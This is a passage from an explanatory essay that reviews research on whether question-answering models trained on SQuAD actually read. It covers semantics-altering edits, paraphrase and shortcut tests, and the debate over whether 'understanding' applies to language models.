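Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, changed the passage instead. They wrote a program to generate fictional football reports, so they knew exactly how each edit affected the answer. Every question comes with three versions of the report. In this example, the question is who scored the farthest goal.

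| Version | What the report contains | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Naomi Daniel curls in a goal from 26 metres, and Amanda Collins scores from 23 | Naomi Daniel |
| Altered | Daniel "almost" curls in a goal from 26 metres, and Collins scores from 23 | Amanda Collins |
| Control | The sentence about Daniel is missing, and Collins scores from 23 | Amanda Collins |

A model trained on Wikipedia may do badly simply because it has never seen a football report of this kind. The scoring therefore counts only the questions where the model gets both the original and the control right:

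score = questions right in all three versions / questions right in the original and control

Suppose a model gets both the original and control versions right for 1,000 questions, and the altered version right for 180 of those. Its score is 18%. The score leaves out questions that the model can't handle because the kind of text is unfamiliar. If the question about Daniel and Collins is among the 1,000, the model can find Daniel when she scores and Collins when Daniel's sentence is missing, so an error on the altered version most likely means that it ignored or misread "almost". Answers with a few extra words still count as correct, so errors at the edges of a span don't lower the score.

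The models trained on SQuAD scored 18% on average. BERT-large scored 15% and the best model, the largest version of ALBERT, scored 29%, while choosing names and numbers at random gave 5%. People answered 87% of the altered questions correctly. Across all the models in the study, including those trained on three other datasets, 82% of the errors on these altered reports repeated the old answer. The reports mention about 11 names on average, so a model merely confused by "almost" could have picked many others.

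Training on SQuAD does little to teach a model such distinctions. Schlegel and colleagues checked 647 questions from four datasets in which an expression like "almost" occurred near the answer, and found only one where it changed which answer was correct. When they trained a small BERT on 12,000 football reports and their altered versions, it scored 98%. Some of that score comes from regularities in the program-generated text, but BERT's design evidently doesn't prevent it from learning that a player who "almost" scored did not score. The low scores therefore reflect a fault in models trained on ordinary reading datasets, and are a poor basis for claims about what a neural network can ever learn.

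Schlegel and colleagues also warn that although a low score on their test suggests that a model answers questions without understanding the text, a high score does not show that it understands. The model may be using another simple rule that the test does not catch.

### Why failing in both directions is stronger evidence

Either kind of failure, on its own, could occur in a model that understands the text. A model might change its answer after a rewording because one of the new words is unfamiliar. It might also keep its answer after a change of meaning because it treats the change as a mistake, as a person might overlook a wrong name in a question. The table compares the results expected from different ways of answering.

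| How the model answers | Same meaning, new wording | New meaning, almost the same wording |
|---|---|---|
| It reads the passage | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer correctly |
| It stumbles over unfamiliar wording | Often changes its answer | Often changes its answer, sometimes wrongly |
| It overlooks small edits | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer |
| It matches a few words | Changes its answer if the edit removes a match | Keeps its answer if the matches remain |

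Of these four, only word matching leads to both kinds of error. A single cause is more plausible than two unrelated weaknesses, especially when the errors depend on which words the question and passage share.

Testing only with changes that preserve the meaning can also reward the wrong models, because a model that never changes its answer passes every such test. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found this problem in natural language inference. They trained BERT to keep its answer when words were replaced by synonyms. The success rate of synonym attacks then fell from 36% to 11%. But when attacks replaced a word with its opposite, so that the model should have changed its answer, their success rate rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa it rose from 56% to 67%.

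Training can reduce both faults at once. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT to treat synonyms as similar and opposites as different, the success rate of synonym attacks fell to about 26% and that of opposite attacks to about 35%. Their synonyms had some of the usual problems (one replaced "continued" with "incessant"), so the success rates for synonyms probably overstate the model's oversensitivity.

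For models trained on SQuAD, the evidence of undersensitivity to changes of meaning is much stronger than the evidence of oversensitivity to rewording. BERT-large lost at most 7% of its F1 in the paraphrase tests that did not select questions because models failed them, and faulty paraphrases may explain half of that loss. In the football reports, it missed the change of meaning 85% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Schlegel and colleagues chose a difficult kind of edit and used artificial text. Still, edits such as adding "almost" provide better evidence that these models don't read than paraphrases do.

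### New questions and new kinds of text

Results on new test questions are more favourable to the models. Miller and colleagues give three reasons a score may differ between an old test set and a new one: years of tuning to the old set, a different kind of text, and chance. Their new Wikipedia questions isolate the effect of tuning fairly well, because little else differs from SQuAD. The table shows how many F1 points people and models lost on each new test set.

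| Source of the new passages | People | BERT-large | Average model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| New York Times | 0.1 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Reddit posts | 2.9 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 3.0 | 11.9 | 17.4 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, people's scores fell more than the average model's did. The fall in the models' scores is therefore not evidence that they fail to understand the text. The new questions are probably slightly harder, or their gold answers slightly less consistent.

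A model that scored one point higher than another on the old test set scored about 0.9 points higher on the new one, and this held all the way up to the best models. If models had been tuned to the old test set, that gain should have shrunk for the later ones, which had benefited from more years of feedback. A high SQuAD score accurately measures how well a model answers questions like SQuAD's.

The score is less accurate as a measure of reading in general. People's scores fell far less than the models' on Amazon reviews, so harder questions can explain only a small part of the models' drop. A person who matched BERT-large's score on Wikipedia would probably do better than it on product reviews.

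Still, the models that did better on SQuAD also did better on product reviews. BiDAF fell from 77.2 to 56.2, while BERT-large fell from 92.7 to 80.8. Each extra point on SQuAD went with 1.4 extra points on the reviews and, less consistently, with about 1.5 on Jia and Liang's worst-case test. Much of what the newer models had learned was useful outside Wikipedia and made them harder to mislead. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they understand nothing, unless they had learned better shortcuts that also work on the reviews.

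### Do scores on other datasets reveal shortcuts?

In August 2025, Štefánik and colleagues measured how much ten models trained on SQuAD relied on five known shortcuts. They then checked whether the models that scored best on other datasets were also those that relied least on shortcuts.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

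A τ of 1 means that the rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance. For TriviaQA, τ was above 0.8, so about nine in ten pairs of models were in the same order. It was about 0.75 for AdversarialQA and NewsQA, 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions. A model's score on Natural Questions gives almost no indication of whether it relies on these shortcuts. The exact values are uncertain because there were only ten models, but the gap between the datasets is large.

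The τ for SQuAD's own development questions was 0.70, higher than for SearchQA or Natural Questions. So models with higher SQuAD scores tended to rely less on shortcuts. This supports a favourable interpretation of Miller and colleagues' results, that some of the progress on SQuAD was progress in reading.

The models' reliance on each shortcut was also fairly modest. When a shortcut stopped working, BERT-base lost 7.2% of its accuracy on average, and a large ELECTRA model lost 3.6%. The biggest losses came from unusual answer lengths, which also trouble people, and from answers far from the question's words. If any one of these shortcuts produced most of the models' correct answers, the losses should have been much larger. But when one shortcut fails on a question, another may still work. Štefánik and colleagues also could only test shortcuts that researchers already knew about, and a model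 may use others.

### Do models take the steps a reader would take?

A more direct approach is to decide in advance how a reader should reach the answer. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) sets three conditions for saying that a model has human-level competence at a task. The model must perform the task correctly, rely mainly on information that a competent speaker would consider relevant, and keep doing so when the text changes in ways that wouldn't trouble such a speaker. Wrong answers after harmless rewording violate only the last condition, and only if they happen often, because competent people make mistakes too.

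They applied this to two skills, using BERT-type models trained on datasets that require them. One skill is comparison. To answer "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask Of Fu Manchu?", a reader has to understand the question, find the two release dates (2003 and 1932) and compare them. If "later" replaces "earlier", the other film becomes the answer, so a model that had ignored the word would now be wrong.

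The other skill is coreference resolution. To test this, Ray Choudhury and colleagues added a sentence about a new person, so that the description in the question fitted that person instead of the old one. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Comparison, original | Comparison, opposite word | Comparison, opposite word not seen in training | Coreference, original | Coreference, new person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
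| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 39.2 |

The models still did well when "earlier" was changed to "later", so they clearly used the word. But their scores fell by more than 20 points when the opposite word had not appeared in the comparison training questions. BERT-base did not score far above the 50 or so that guessing between the two films would give. The meaning changed in both tests, so most of the difference in scores must come from the wording. The models seem to have learned how to respond to particular words, but only partly grasp what it means for one thing to come before another.

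The coreference results are worse, but they don't show what the models did instead. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tried simple rules, such as picking a name of the right type from the sentence most similar to the question. The best rule reached an F1 of 21.5, while even their smallest BERT model scored 50.9. The claim that a model "uses a shortcut" therefore needs some care, because a model can fail to take a reader's steps without following any rule that researchers have written down.

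They also tried to observe the steps more directly, by calculating how much each word contributed to the model's answer. Two common methods gave different results. For RoBERTa-large on comparison questions, one matched the results of the edits in 67% of cases and the other in only 34%. At least one of them must often be wrong about which words mattered, so neither is reliable enough for judging whether a model reads the text.

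### Does "understand" apply to models at all?

Researchers could agree on what a model does and still disagree about whether to call it understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the debate, notes that the word has no generally accepted definition and that a model may qualify under one account but not another.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues consider "reading comprehension" a misleading name for what BERT-type models do, and suggest "information retrieval" as more accurate. People understand a text by connecting it to what they already know, and fail when they lack the necessary concepts, but a neural network produces an output for any text, even if its weights are random. Instead of asking whether a model understands, the researchers propose asking whether it finds its answers by valid methods, which experiments can address.

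*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) goes further, arguing that language models can't understand what their words mean, however intelligent they seem. On this view, a model must understand the world before it can understand language, and a model that has only processed text has no access to the world. If this is right, even a perfect score on every rewording test wouldn't show that a model understands the text. A fall in score is also no evidence for this view, because the argument doesn't depend on test scores.

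Other researchers treat understanding as a matter of degree. Ray Choudhury and colleagues themselves point out that teachers often do this when they say a pupil has partly understood something. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels by what happens inside a model. At the lowest level, the model connects different descriptions of the same thing. At the second, it connects things with facts about them and keeps track of changes. At the highest, it finds a principle that explains many facts, so it no longer has to memorise each one.

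The lowest level is closely related to rewording. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared whenever a text, in any of several languages, named or described the Golden Gate Bridge, or a picture showed it. When they strengthened the pattern, the model described itself as the bridge, so the pattern evidently affected its answers. A model with a similar pattern for the Second World War would have at least part of what it needs to treat "the Second World War" and "World War II" as the same answer.

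Beckmann and Queloz add that such mechanisms exist alongside memorised text and shallow rules in the same model. They therefore see little point in asking whether a model as a whole understands, and would ask instead which mechanism produces its answers on a given task. This view fits the mixed results for SQuAD models better than a simple yes or no, but the evidence comes from a much larger language model, and BERT may not work the same way.

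Both camps can accept that a model may reach an answer differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a method just because people don't use it. A program that adds numbers in an unusual way can still add if it gives correct sums for numbers it has never seen. By that standard, picking the name next to the largest number would be a bad way to find who scored the farthest goal even if some people used it, because it fails when the player "almost" scored.

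However, unusual methods do make test scores harder to interpret. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a test designed for people is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do. A teacher can judge a pupil's reading from a few questions because a pupil who answers those correctly can usually answer related ones. A person who found 90% of SQuAD's answers would be very unlikely to overlook "almost" in a football report, so that score is a good sign that a person reads carefully. BERT-large found about as many answers but missed most changes of this kind. The score is therefore much weaker evidence of careful reading for BERT than for a person, even if BERT understands a little.
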